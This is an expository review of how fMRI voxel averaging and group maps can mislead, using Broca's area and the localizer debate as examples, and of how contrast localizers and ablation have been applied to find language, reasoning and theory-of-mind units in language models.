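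This makes adaptation a good candidate for finding the identity neurons that decoding had missed. Dubois reports a test in the same two monkeys. Each block of images either repeated one photograph or varied the person, the viewpoint, or both. A patch with neurons tuned to identity should respond more when the person keeps changing, and a patch with neurons tuned to viewpoint should respond more when the viewpoint does.

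Neither effect was consistent across the two monkeys. One monkey's results were roughly as expected for AL and AM, but the other's were not. The neurons were known to distinguish viewpoints, and decoding had detected this, so the test clearly missed information that was there. Dubois thought the test was probably underpowered, with only 10 runs in one monkey and 12 in the other, and did not treat the result as evidence against the method.

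A positive result would also have been ambiguous. Monkeys, like people, may stop paying attention to a face that never changes, and attention strongly affects the fMRI signal, so a patch could respond more to a changing series of faces even if none of its neurons were tuned to identity. The drop could also come from an earlier area. If neurons there adapt to the repeated picture, they send weaker signals onward, and because the blood-oxygen signal depends heavily on a region's input, the later area will seem to have adapted too. Adaptation can therefore show that some neurons along the pathway distinguish A from B, but it doesn't reliably show that they are in the voxel where the signal falls.

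### When a voxel does represent its neurons

Faces are much easier to tell apart from objects than from each other, and recordings from patients suggest why. *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal the Selectivity of a Human Face Area (2021)* describes neurons in a region that fMRI had shown to respond more to faces than to objects. Most of the neurons that responded to pictures were strongly selective for faces, and this selectivity emerged soon after the picture appeared.

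In Laurent and colleagues' two patients, face-selective neurons mostly followed the direction of the scan signal. They made up 45 of the 52 neurons that responded to pictures at the site where faces raise the signal, and 99 of the 127 at the site where faces lower it. Because neighbouring neurons mostly agree, averaging their responses removes very little of the contrast between faces and objects. In this respect, the contrast resembles viewpoint in the monkey's AL.

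The recordings do not show whether neighbouring neurons in these regions also prefer the same individual faces. Laurent and colleagues looked only for responses that separated faces from objects. A region can respond uniformly to faces in general even if neighbouring neurons prefer different individuals. A scan would then accurately show the region's response to faces but reveal nothing about its responses to individuals.

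### Smaller voxels

Scanners with a magnetic field of 7 tesla, rather than the usual 3, produce a stronger signal and so allow smaller voxels. Essa Yacoub and colleagues used one to image orientation columns in people in 2008. The columns are about 0.7 to 0.8 mm wide, so a voxel has to be smaller than that to have a good chance of lying mostly within one. The 2018 failure to find columns with 0.9 mm voxels is consistent with this result, but it shows that small voxels alone are not enough. Neighbouring columns share blood vessels, and veins carry the change in oxygen away from the neurons that caused it. The usual type of scan is sensitive to these veins, so its real resolution can be worse than its voxel size.

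As of 2026, the most active use of submillimetre scanning is to separate the layers of the cortex. Signals from the eyes arrive mainly in the middle layers of V1, while feedback from later areas arrives mainly above and below them. An ordinary voxel would merge these signals because it spans most of the cortex's thickness of 2 to 4 mm. Researchers can now record from different layers in early visual cortex and in an object-selective region while people look at photographs. They can combine these scans with much faster electrical recordings from the scalp to estimate when information flows forward and when it flows back.

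Smaller voxels give a weaker signal, small head movements degrade the data more, and covering the whole brain takes longer. Many 7-tesla studies therefore still use larger voxels. The scans behind the 2022 orientation map used 1.8 mm voxels, with up to 40 sessions per person.

Smaller voxels also help less when the neurons are scattered. Voxels of around 0.4 mm are among the smallest used for functional scans of people. If a 1 mm voxel contains 40,000 neurons, a 0.4 mm voxel contains about 2,600. Chance imbalances between two scattered populations are proportionally about four times as large in the smaller voxels, and the same tissue contains about 16 times as many voxels. But each voxel gives only about a sixteenth of the signal. If the noise in each voxel stays the same, this loss exactly cancels the two gains, and the finer scan contains no more information about which population is active.

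Smaller voxels help when neurons are arranged in columns or layers, because nearly all the neurons in a voxel that fits inside one column or layer share a property. Electrode recordings found no such arrangement among the identity neurons in the monkey face patch AL. Reading identity from that patch with fMRI would take a much better signal or voxels close to the size of single neurons.

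## Language and effortful thought in the frontal lobe: group averages and individual localizers

A voxel averages over neurons, and most fMRI studies then average over people. If their brains are laid out differently, the average can show a response that none of them has. Broca's area is a well-studied example. It responds to language, but it also seems to respond to arithmetic, memory tasks and other effortful thinking, so neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether it is specialized for language or does something more general. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, analysed each person's brain separately and found that the area contains language-selective regions next to regions that respond to many kinds of effortful thinking.

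### How a group map is made

No two brains have the same shape, so researchers need a rule for matching a point in one brain to a point in another. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Software stretches and squeezes each person's scan until it matches a template, a standard brain with x, y and z coordinates.
2. It resamples the warped scan, so that everyone's data lie on the same grid of voxels.
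3. It blurs the image by replacing each voxel's value with a weighted average of the values around it. This reduces noise and hides small mismatches between brains.
4. For each person and each voxel, it estimates the difference in signal between two conditions, such as reading sentences and reading nonsense words.
5. The analyst takes one voxel at a time and tests whether the difference, averaged over people, is greater than zero.

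*Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data* (Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues, 2022) describes the first four steps, with 2 mm voxels and a blur about 4 mm wide. The study did not include the fifth step, which assumes that a given coordinate marks the same place in every brain.

That assumption often fails, because warping matches the brain's shape, and function follows shape only loosely. *Divide and conquer* (Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher, 2006) gives the example of V1, the first visual area. It lies along the same fold in everyone, but a map made from ten postmortem brains shows that its template coordinates differ from person to person. Matching the folds themselves improves alignment for early visual areas, but does little for the temporal lobe regions that respond to faces or places. Broca's area is especially difficult to align. Its folds vary in size and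 shape between people, and the borders between its types of cortex, visible only under a microscope, do not follow the folds closely.

Lipkin and colleagues measured how much the location of language tissue varies between people. They used scans of 806 people who read or listened to language and a degraded version of it. In each person, they marked the 10% of voxels that responded most strongly to language, then calculated the percentage of people in whom each voxel of a shared template was marked. The highest percentage was 82%, or 90% when the brains were aligned by their folds. So even at the most consistent location, 10% to 18% of people had no strong language response, depending on the alignment method.

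The amount of language tissue varied too. Within the usual left-hemisphere language areas, the median person had 1,908 voxels with a significant response, and the middle half of the group had between 1,197 and 2,594. Some of this variation must be noise, since most people did the task for only about 12 minutes.

### A response that nobody has

Suppose a coordinate in the frontal lobe falls in language tissue in 12 of 20 people (60%) and in general-effort tissue in the other 8. In language tissue, the signal rises by 1% during a language task and does not change during a hard memory task. General-effort tissue shows the reverse.

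| | Language task | Hard memory task |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people with language tissue there | 1.0% | 0 |
| 8 people with general-effort tissue there | 0 | 1.0% |
| Group average | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The group average shows a response to both tasks, although no tissue in any individual responds to both. A researcher who saw only the last row might conclude that this part of the brain performs a function that language and memory share.

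A significance test will not reveal the mistake of treating the group average as a description of a piece of tissue. If measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points per person, the t-statistics will be around 4.6 for language and 3.1 for memory, both with p < 0.01. Scanning 60 people in the same proportions raises them to about 8.0 and 5.4, which only makes the researcher more confident. The tests are correct, because the average response to each task is above zero.

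Individual data would reveal the problem, because the people who respond to one task at this coordinate do not respond to the other. But blurring can hide this even in individual data, because it mixes signals from the two regions wherever they share a border.

### Language and effort in Broca's area

Fedorenko and her co-authors avoided the group average by using a functional localizer. Forty people read sentences and lists of pronounceable nonwords. After each sentence or list, they saw a single word or nonword and judged whether it had been in what they just read. Language tissue should respond more to the sentences. Remembering nonwords is harder, so tissue that responds to effort in general should respond more to the nonword lists.

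Each person also did at least one of six other tasks, with 13 to 16 people per task. Each task had an easy and a hard version, and earlier studies had reported that all six activate Broca's area or its surroundings. In one, people added small or large numbers. In two others, they remembered either locations or digits, with more to remember in the hard version. The last three required them to suppress a habitual response. One of these was the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

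To define the regions, the team used template outlines of Brodmann areas 44 and 45, which together make up Broca's area. Within each outline, a person's language region was the set of voxels that responded more to sentences than to nonwords at p < 0.001. The general-effort region was the set that responded more to nonwords than to sentences at the same threshold. The team found each kind of region in at least 90% of people and averaged the response over its voxels. For the reading task, they defined the regions without the first run of scans and measured the response in that run. Data for the other six tasks came from separate runs.

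The table gives the difference in signal between conditions, as a percentage of the baseline signal.

| Comparison | Language region, area 45 | Language region, area 44 | General-effort region, area 45 | General-effort region, area 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences minus nonwords | 0.35 | 0.32 | −0.38 | −0.35 |
| Arithmetic, hard minus easy | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Memory for locations | −0.33 | −0.15 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
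| Memory for digits | −0.04 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Suppression task, version 1 | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Suppression task, version 2 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Stroop task | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The general-effort regions responded more to the hard version of every task, and 11 of the 12 differences were significant. The exception was memory for digits in area 45. The language region in area 45 did not respond significantly more to the hard version of any task, and its signal fell when people had to remember more locations.

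The language region in area 44 is less selective. It responded significantly to the digit-memory and Stroop tasks, and both responses were almost as large as its preference for sentences. These two tasks may involve language, since people often rehearse digits silently and the Stroop task uses printed words. The team also blurred the scans, which may have spread some signal from the neighboring general-effort tissue. The data do not show which explanation is right. Fedorenko and colleagues summarized the language tissue as responding little to any other task, which fits area 45 much better than area 44.

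In individual brains, the language region appeared to be surrounded in front, behind, above and below by tissue that responds to effortful thought in general. The language region's exact position varied from person to person, as in the 60/40 example.

The localizer may make the two regions look somewhat more separate than they are. It defines the language region as voxels that respond more to sentences than to nonwords, and the general-effort region as voxels with the opposite pattern, so no voxel can belong to both. In a voxel with equal amounts of language and general-effort tissue, the two effects would cancel, and the voxel would belong to neither region. The experiment therefore shows that Broca's area contains language-selective tissue, but not that the whole area divides neatly into two types.

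### What this means for database studies

Meta-analytic databases consist mostly of coordinates from group maps. If brains vary as in the 60/40 example, language studies and memory studies will both report activity at the same coordinate. A database will then show little selectivity there, even if every person has perfectly selective tissue nearby. So Poldrack's weak result for Broca's area is poor evidence that the tissue there is unselective.

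In *The Extended Language Network*, a study of 772 people, Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026) measured how much less selective for language a region looks when it is taken from a group atlas instead of located in each person. They subtracted the response to a hard spatial memory task from the response to sentences, first for all the voxels in an atlas region and then for the 10% that responded most to language in each person. In one part of the left temporal lobe, the difference was 1.39 for the whole region and 2.80 for the individually chosen voxels. Across the regions of a more finely divided atlas, the averages were 0.50 and 1.02. Some frontal regions appeared to respond to both tasks when the team used all the voxels, although the two responses hardly overlapped in any one person.

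This comparison exaggerates the effect of individual differences, because the best tenth of a region will usually be more selective than the whole, even if that tenth is in the same place in everyone. Lipkin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by building group regions from the voxels where the most people had language responses. These regions showed larger language effects than those from a standard atlas, but individually defined regions showed even larger effects, so both the size of the region and its position in each person matter.

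The low Bayes factor still applies when a researcher has only a published coordinate, because it describes the evidence that such coordinates provide. Finding the language region in each volunteer first should give stronger evidence, but it is hard to say how much stronger, because six tasks are not a random sample of everything people do. The advantage should also be smaller in area 44, where digits and the Stroop task produced responses nearly as large as the one used to define the region. With either method, the conclusion also depends on the prior probability that the volunteer was using language.

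More database studies are unlikely to settle what Broca's area does. *Domain‐general and domain‐specific functional networks of Broca's area underlying language processing* (Bulut, 2023) used a database to examine three parts of the area and linked each to both a language-specific network and a more general one. We would expect this result whether each part contains separate language-specific and general tissue or the same tissue does both jobs.

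### Selecting and testing on the same data

Fedorenko and colleagues left out a run to avoid circular selection, the error of choosing voxels because they show an effect and then using the same data as evidence of that effect. In a common version, which Saxe and colleagues call "voxel-sniffing", a researcher predicts that a region will respond more to task A than to task B, searches the neighbourhood for the voxel with the largest difference, and presents that voxel's response as support for the prediction.

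Suppose the tasks do not differ anywhere and the researcher searches 100 voxels for the largest difference. Chance will make some differences positive and others negative. If the errors are independent, the largest will average about 2.5 standard errors above zero, which looks like a clear result. In new data, the same voxel would show no difference on average. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so the bias is usually smaller in practice, but searching more voxels makes it larger. If there is a real effect, circular selection exaggerates its size.

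The remedy is to choose the voxels with one set of data and measure their response with another, so that noise that helped a voxel get chosen doesn't affect the test. Researchers can also define the region using all the runs but one, measure its response in the run left out, and repeat this until each run has been left out once. Lipkin and colleagues did this, which let them use all their data without testing a voxel on the data that selected it.

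Choosing a region in advance also reduces the number of tests. With 50,000 voxels and a threshold of p < 0.001, noise alone would make about 50 voxels look active. Correcting for so many tests makes small effects hard to find. Saxe and colleagues cite a database in which 49% of 1,705 articles gave only uncorrected p-values. With only a few regions, the correction is mild. In one of their examples, a region that responds to pictures of bodies responded slightly more to body parts seen from someone else's viewpoint than from one's own. A whole-brain analysis of 12 people did not detect this preference, but two laboratories with different scanners and pictures both found it after localizing the region.

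### The dispute over localizers

Saxe and her co-authors were answering Karl Friston and colleagues, who had criticized functional localizers as a step backwards in experimental design. Friston and Henson (2006) replied in the same issue with *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*. Both sides accepted that brains vary and that researchers can analyse individuals separately. They disagreed about whether to find a region in a separate scan and whether to reduce the region's activity to one average response.

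Friston and Henson's most basic objection was that a localizer presupposes its answer. If researchers select voxels because they respond to faces, they can only learn about "the functional selectivity of functionally selective voxels". This is true of the comparison that defines the region, but not of later tests. The reading localizer did not guarantee that the language region in area 45 would be unresponsive to arithmetic, and the one in area 44 did respond to two of the other tasks.

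Researchers can also find the localizer's language network without a language task. Parts of the brain that work together tend to have signals that rise and fall together, even when a person lies still with nothing to do. Researchers use these correlations, called functional connectivity, to map networks. *Intrinsic functional connectivity delineates transmodal language functions* (Salvo, Anderson and Braga, 2025) reports that a language network mapped this way in individuals overlaps in detail with the regions that reading activates.

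The objection about context is harder to dismiss. Face localizers often ask people to watch for repeated pictures. If the main experiment uses a different task, the face region may behave differently there, or another region may do the work. Friston and Henson therefore recommended a factorial design, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another. For Broca's area, it might look like this, with each letter standing for the response in one condition:

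| | Easy memory test | Hard memory test |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | a | b |
| Nonwords | c | d |

The effect of language is (a + b) − (c + d), and the effect of difficulty is (b + d) − (a + c). The interaction, (a − c) − (b − d), shows whether the preference for sentences depends on difficulty. If the four measurements are independent and equally noisy, the errors in the three effects are uncorrelated. Researchers can therefore choose voxels by their language effect and test them for difficulty or the interaction in the same data, without circular selection.

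Fedorenko and colleagues' reading task resembled only two of these conditions, a and d, because its sentences were also easier to remember. That task alone could not have separated the effect of language from the effect of ease, so the six other tasks matter.

A factorial design does not give an unbiased estimate of the effect that defined the region. Friston and Henson replied that nobody would use an effect to restrict the search for itself, but Saxe and colleagues had already described an experiment that required measuring the defining effect again. A region near the hippocampus responds more to pictures of furnished rooms than to faces or single objects. To find out whether it responds to the furniture or to the layout, Russell Epstein and Nancy Kanwisher first located the region and then, in a second experiment, showed furnished rooms, empty rooms and the furniture without the room.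 Empty rooms produced as strong a response as furnished ones, which pointed to the layout. If they had used the same data to choose the voxels and to measure the responses, selection would have inflated the response to furnished rooms, and the furniture might have seemed to matter.

The two sides also disagreed about efficiency. Saxe and colleagues argued that a factorial design spends scanning time on combinations that may be of no interest. Friston and Henson answered that analysing all the data in one model gives more precise estimates than splitting the data in two. They were also right that the gain in statistical power comes from searching fewer voxels, and a voxel-by-voxel analysis can be restricted in the same way. But it is useful for laboratories to share a short test for the same region, and localizers have become short. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language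 network* describes one example.

Friston and Henson's last major complaint was that localizers encourage researchers to ignore the rest of the brain. They wrote that non-experts asked where the brain processes faces will name the fusiform face area, although the usual localizer activates several other regions. Saxe and colleagues replied that researchers can study several regions together or add a whole-brain analysis. Later work supports both sides. The traditional focus on a few frontal and temporal regions had left others poorly understood, but when Wolna and colleagues searched the whole brain with a language localizer, they found 17 areas outside the well-known network that responded to both written and spoken language. Fourteen of these responded more to language than to the spatial memory task.

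Researchers still use localizers, and increasingly combine them with maps of whole networks in individual brains. In 2006, Friston and Henson had suspected that localizers would disappear.

### Scanning a few people for many hours

A typical study scans each person for an hour or two, which is often too little to map a single brain in detail. In *Parallel Interdigitated Distributed Networks within the Individual Estimated by Intrinsic Functional Connectivity*, Braga and Buckner (2017) instead scanned four women 24 times each, with seven minutes of rest in every session. They were studying the default mode network, which is most active at rest.

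Group studies had usually shown this as one network, but Braga and Buckner found two in each of the four women. The two networks had neighbouring regions in at least eight parts of the cortex, and only one was linked to tissue next to the hippocampus. Braga and Buckner found the pattern in half of each woman's sessions and tested it in the other half. All 20 tests, covering five parts of the cortex in each woman, confirmed that the two networks were distinct.

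When they also applied the regions chosen for one woman to another woman's scans, the clear separation into two networks mostly disappeared, even though each woman had both. Averaging across a group relies on the same mistaken assumption that a coordinate belongs to the same network in everyone.

Ladwig, Kermani and colleagues (2026), in *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*, applied this approach to the side of the frontal lobe, scanning each of ten people for about two hours at rest and six hours during tasks. They checked the reliability of the maps in two people who had extra scans. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), maps from two halves of the same person's data scored 0.79 and maps from different people scored 0.34, so most of the differences between people were not noise.

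In the group map, the frontoparietal network, which researchers associate with planning and control, formed a large, continuous area covering 36% of the side of the frontal lobe. In individuals, the network covered 25% on average and usually consisted of several pieces. Only one of the ten people had a large, continuous area like the group map's. In six people from another dataset, scanned at 7 tesla, the network covered 24% on average, compared with 35.5% in the group map.

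Four of the ten people had patches of language tissue inside the territory that the group map assigned to the frontoparietal network. The patches responded to language but not to a spatial memory task, while frontoparietal tissue beside them did the opposite. In the other six people, the same part of the frontal lobe did not respond more to language than to spatial memory. This resembles the 60/40 example with the proportions reversed, although the four patches were not necessarily at exactly the same coordinate.

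The patches also support Friston and Henson's warning that different people might use different regions for the same task, and that averaging over functionally defined regions could hide this. A language localizer that searched only the usual language areas would have missed all four patches. Ladwig and colleagues found them because they mapped the whole side of the frontal lobe before asking what each piece did.

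Ten people are too few to show how common a particular arrangement is. Larger collections have less data per person but cover more of the variation. *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities* describes a collection of more than 53,000 individual network maps from over 9,900 people. Researchers can use it, like the language atlas of Lipkin and colleagues, to look up how often a coordinate belongs to a given network. For an old study that published only group coordinates, a label such as "language tissue in 60% of people" is more accurate than "language area".

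### What a localizer leaves unsolved

A localizer selects voxels but cannot separate the neurons within them. Each voxel in the 2012 study measured 2.1 by 2.1 by 4 mm, which would hold about 780,000 neurons at an average density. If a voxel in area 44 responds to both sentences and the Stroop task, the same neurons may respond to both, or the voxel may contain two intermixed populations that each respond to one. Wolna and colleagues face the same problem with three areas, two in the cerebellum and one in the thalamus, that responded to language but not selectively. Braga and Buckner likewise expected that their networks might divide further at a higher resolution.

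The chosen voxels can also change from one scan to the next. Duncan, Pattamadilok and colleagues (2009), in *Consistency and variability in functional localisers*, ran word and object localizers twice in 45 people and measured how much the selected voxels overlapped. When the overlap is poor, the region includes voxels that do not belong in it, which makes the main experiment less sensitive and can bias its results. More scanning per person helps but does not make the voxels smaller.

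The choice of comparison is a separate problem, because sentences differ from nonwords in grammar, word meaning and the story they tell. The label "language region" may therefore cover several processes that a theory of language should separate. *Language-related domain-specific and domain-general systems in the human brain* criticizes Fedorenko's group for defining the language system by this comparison, and argues that even simple reading tasks activate regions with more general functions. The six other tasks in the 2012 study partly answer this criticism, because a region that handled effort in general should have responded to them, but they cannot show which part of language processing the region carries out.

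Individual localizers also cannot rule out functions that nobody tested. Wolna and colleagues called a region selective if it responded more to language than to one spatial memory task, and they acknowledge that some of these regions may respond just as strongly to music or gestures.

Changing the comparison can also change which regions seem to process language. The left caudate and putamen, two structures deep in the brain, responded slightly more to written sentences than to nonwords. But when 86 of the participants listened to both clear and unintelligibly distorted passages from *Alice in Wonderland*, neither structure responded reliably more to the clear speech. With the reading comparison alone, both might have been counted as language areas.

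## Language units in language models: the localizer method carried over

Researchers can also run the sentences-against-nonwords localizer on a language model, then switch off the units it selects and see which abilities the model loses. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues did this with ten models in *The LLM Language Network* (2025). Switching off the selected units, 1% of each model's total, badly damaged the models' grammatical ability, while switching off the same number of random units had little effect.

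In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) also recommended borrowing functional localization, measurements of selectivity and causal manipulation from neuroscience. They sort such methods by David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes, by what steps, and in which physical parts. A cash register, for example, adds numbers by carrying digits from column to column, using gears or silicon. They think most interpretability research has concentrated on the parts and neglected what the system computes. A localizer finds parts, so whether those parts should be called a "language network" depends on how well the stimuli represent language.

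### The procedure

Language models read text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the following steps:

1. They took 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 lists of twelve nonwords from the materials for human scanning, and cut each to at most 12 tokens.
2. They recorded every unit at the output of every layer when the model reached the last token. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer has 131,072 units in this sense.
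3. For each unit, they compared the size of its activation for sentences and for nonwords with Welch's t, which is (mean for sentences − mean for nonwords) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two conditions.
4. They ranked the units by t and took the top 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% as the language units.
5. They removed these units and tested the model on three language benchmarks. In one of them, BLiMP, the model sees pairs of nearly identical sentences and should give the grammatical one a higher probability.
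6. They repeated the test after removing the same number of units drawn at random from the rest, and averaged over three draws.

Averaging their results over the ten models and three benchmarks gives these scores:

| Units removed | Score without language units | Score without random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.0 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

Some of the models that lost 1% of their units scored close to chance (50%) on BLiMP. One of them repeated the word "fool" when prompted with "The quick brown fox". Even at 0.125%, performance fell by 0.8 standard deviations when the lost units were language units and by 0.1 when they were random.

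But the effect varied widely between models. EPFL, the Swiss university where several of the researchers work, announced the result under a heading about fewer than 100 "extremely relevant" neurons. The smallest fraction removed was fewer than 100 units in three of the ten models, and removing them lowered scores by 24 points in Gemma-2B, 8 in GPT2-Large and 2 in GPT2-XL. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 163 units lowered scores by less than 2 points. The team located language units in 18 models but tested the effect of removing them in ten, though later work tends to cite the finding for all 18, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) does.

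### Sentences, words and tokens

Sentences and nonword lists differ in grammar and meaning, which complicates the human localizer, and for a language model they also differ in how they split into tokens. A common word is usually a single token, but a nonword such as "ummosite" breaks into several. Cutting the text to 12 tokens therefore keeps most of a sentence but perhaps only the first few nonwords, and the last token may come from the middle of one. Some "language units" might simply distinguish whole words from fragments.

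AlKhamissi and colleagues partly answer this by also recording the units' responses to new material. The responses resembled those of the human language network, which responds most to sentences, less to scrambled real words and to grammatical sentences built from nonwords, and least to scrambled nonwords. Scrambled real words are made of familiar tokens, so familiarity can't explain why sentences produce a stronger response. The units also responded less to arithmetic and computer code. They might still respond to anything that resembles ordinary English prose, whether because of its grammar, its meaning or its predictability. In EPFL's announcement, Martin Schrimpf, one of the senior researchers, describes the control condition as "random word lists", but the team used nonwords. Lists of real words would have made a stricter localizer.

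The team's comparison with human brains adds less evidence than it seems to. They used the units' activations to predict fMRI responses in people who read the same sentences, and language units did better than random units when the sets were very small. At 0.5% and 1% of units, the difference was not significant in either of the two datasets, even though removing the 1% set did so much damage. Even untrained models predict brain activity better than chance, according to *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022).

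A narrower contrast avoids most of the problem with tokens. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) compared grammatical sentences with nearly identical ungrammatical ones, covering 67 points of English grammar in seven models. They found largely different units for different points of grammar. The main exception was agreement, such as the match between "keys" and "are". Two kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb and pronoun-antecedent, shared 15% to 23% of their units on average, compared with 6% to 8% for agreement and other grammar. No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 points. This suggests that the "language network" is a collection of units with different functions, much as the human language region may support several processes.

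### A top fraction always exists

Step 4 returns a "language network" for any model, even one with no language-selective units. If none of the 131,072 units responded differently to sentences and nonwords, the top 1% would still have an average t of about 2.7 by chance, which would look convincing for a single unit. As with voxels chosen for their large effects, evidence of specialization has to come from new data or, in a model, from ablation.

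Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested the localizer's stability by splitting the 1,000 sentence pairs for each point of grammar in half and running it on each half. The two sets of units overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the point of grammar. When the team assigned the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" at random, the overlap was 1.03%, about the level expected by chance. A computer generated the sentences from templates, so the two halves resemble each other more than two samples of natural text would. But these units also overlapped substantially with units found using other collections of sentences, so the top fraction does reflect something real in these models.

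The importance of the selected units is less clear. Removing them lowered the models' performance on the unused half of the sentences by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average loss was 20.9 points in one model and 0.8 in another, and the grammatical phenomena with the most stable units did not show larger losses. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a similar contrast for parts of speech in Llama-3. Removing key neurons changed the part of speech in 59% of cases for adjectives and 22% for nouns, compared with about 4% to 5% for random neurons.

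*TopoLM* (2024) selects every unit that passes a significance test, rather than a fixed fraction of units. Usefully, this rule can return an empty set. But a model's activations contain no measurement noise, so with hundreds of stimuli even a tiny difference can be significant, and the rule may select a large share of the model. Neither rule finds a natural boundary. In the ten models of AlKhamissi and colleagues, the damage kept growing as the selected fraction rose from 0.125% to 1%, so there were relevant units beyond the smallest set.

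Random units are also an imperfect comparison. They match the language units in number but not in layer or activation size, and some units may matter to everything a model does. In Gemma-2B, removing a random 0.5% of units lowered performance by 0.8 points, but removing a random 1% lowered it by 9.5, plausibly because at least one of the three larger draws included a few of these broadly important units. If a language set contains them too, removing it will damage language along with everything else.

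### Needed for language, or for any task in words

People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and work out what others believe. AlKhamissi and colleagues report no such separation in language models. A model without its language units can't process the language in its input, so it fails at any task described in words. Their ablations therefore support the claim that the units are needed for language, but not the claim that they are needed only for language.

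Han, Andreas and colleagues did find a separation when they used a different method on six larger models (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, 2026). They wrote pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two versions by the effect a small change in that activation would have on the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron scores high if its activation differs between the versions and the model's answer depends on that activation. They selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks.

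They then replaced those neurons' activations during a different task with the values they would have had in the other version of the problem.

| Source of the neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks of the same kind | Accuracy lost on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
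| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

All the differences except the one for social reasoning were statistically significant. This is the best evidence here that language models have specialized parts, and it seems to contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues' findings.

The two results are compatible because the methods define "language" differently. Both versions of a problem contain almost the same words, so most of the processing they share cancels out, as in an fMRI subtraction. The comparison leaves neurons that determine a specific choice, such as whether the verb should be "is" or "are". A model can lose those neurons and still solve a problem in words, but this doesn't show that it could do without the rest of its language processing.

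The intervention similarly misses any neuron that has the same value in both versions, because replacing one value with the other changes nothing, even if the task depends on that neuron. Han and colleagues checked this in one model by setting the neurons to zero instead. Removing language neurons this way lowered performance by 8.5 points on other language tasks and 0.7 points elsewhere, so the separation remained, though the effect was less than half as large.

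The separation also depends on the threshold. In the same model, removing the top 0.05% of neurons did 13 times as much damage within a domain as outside it. Removing the top 5% lowered the ratio to 2.6 and reduced scores on other kinds of tasks by 16.6 points. The domains therefore seem to have distinct core neurons but no clear boundaries between them.

Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model that fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. Its neurons overlapped 2.7 times as much within domains as across them, but most of this came from language, the one domain it can handle. This is reassuring because the same prompts and top-fraction rule did not produce clear reasoning modules in a model that can't reason.

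### Arithmetic and other people's beliefs

The localizer method works much less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted the human localizer for effortful thought by comparing hard and easy arithmetic. For theory of mind, which is reasoning about what others believe or want, they compared ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or signs. They removed the top 1% of units for each ability in ten models, eight of which were either new or different versions of those in the language experiment.

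Averaged over all ten, the scores were:

| Benchmark | Intact | Without localized units | Without random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 37.5 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| Theory of mind | 64.9 | 60.0 | 60.1 |

On the theory-of-mind test, removing the localized units did no more damage on average than removing random ones. On the false-belief questions alone, removing the localized units lowered accuracy slightly more, by 10.8 points against 7.9. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, accuracy on those questions fell from 82% to 77% without the localized units and to 47% without random ones. The mathematics test was also poorly suited to some models, because guessing gives 25% and one model scored 24.8% with all its units intact.

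The team reported specialization for reasoning in three models and for theory of mind in four, with significant p-values for those groups. But they appear to have grouped the models by the same results they then tested, which is the circular selection that fMRI researchers learned to avoid. Their conclusion that the results were mixed is fair.

Two of them then took part in a larger test, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), which covered 11 language models and five models that also process images. It compared the effects of removing the most activated 1% of units, the least activated 1%, and random units. Removing the most activated units did not cause a significantly larger drop in performance on any benchmark. On one mathematics test, removing the least activated units did the most harm. Removing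 the arithmetic units also hurt performance on all three theory-of-mind tests more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. The study did not retest the language localizer, so the earlier results stand, but it shows that a contrast borrowed from neuroscience need not find the units a model uses for a task.

Ten stories per condition may have been too few. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, generated 1,400 stories and questions based on four kinds of experiment that had located the theory-of-mind network in people. In each of 20 models, they selected only units that passed a significance test, up to 1% of the model. On average, removing these units lowered performance on theory of mind and pragmatics (understanding what speakers imply) slightly more than removing control units did.

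The result is encouraging but doesn't identify a theory-of-mind network. Only three of the eight localizers built from the stories picked out units whose removal clearly did more damage than the controls. Different sets of stories also picked out units at different depths in the model, whereas in people such experiments activate the same region. And removing the units lowered performance about as much on entity tracking, which means keeping track of where things are. Many false-belief stories are about an object that someone moves while another person is away, so the localizer may have found units that track objects rather than beliefs.

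### Averages that remain

Every model gets its own localizer, so the problem of a group map that matches no individual brain disappears. Researchers don't have to align one model with another or smooth activity across neighbouring units. Unit 57 in one model has no special relation to unit 57 in another, so nobody would average the two and treat the result as a location.

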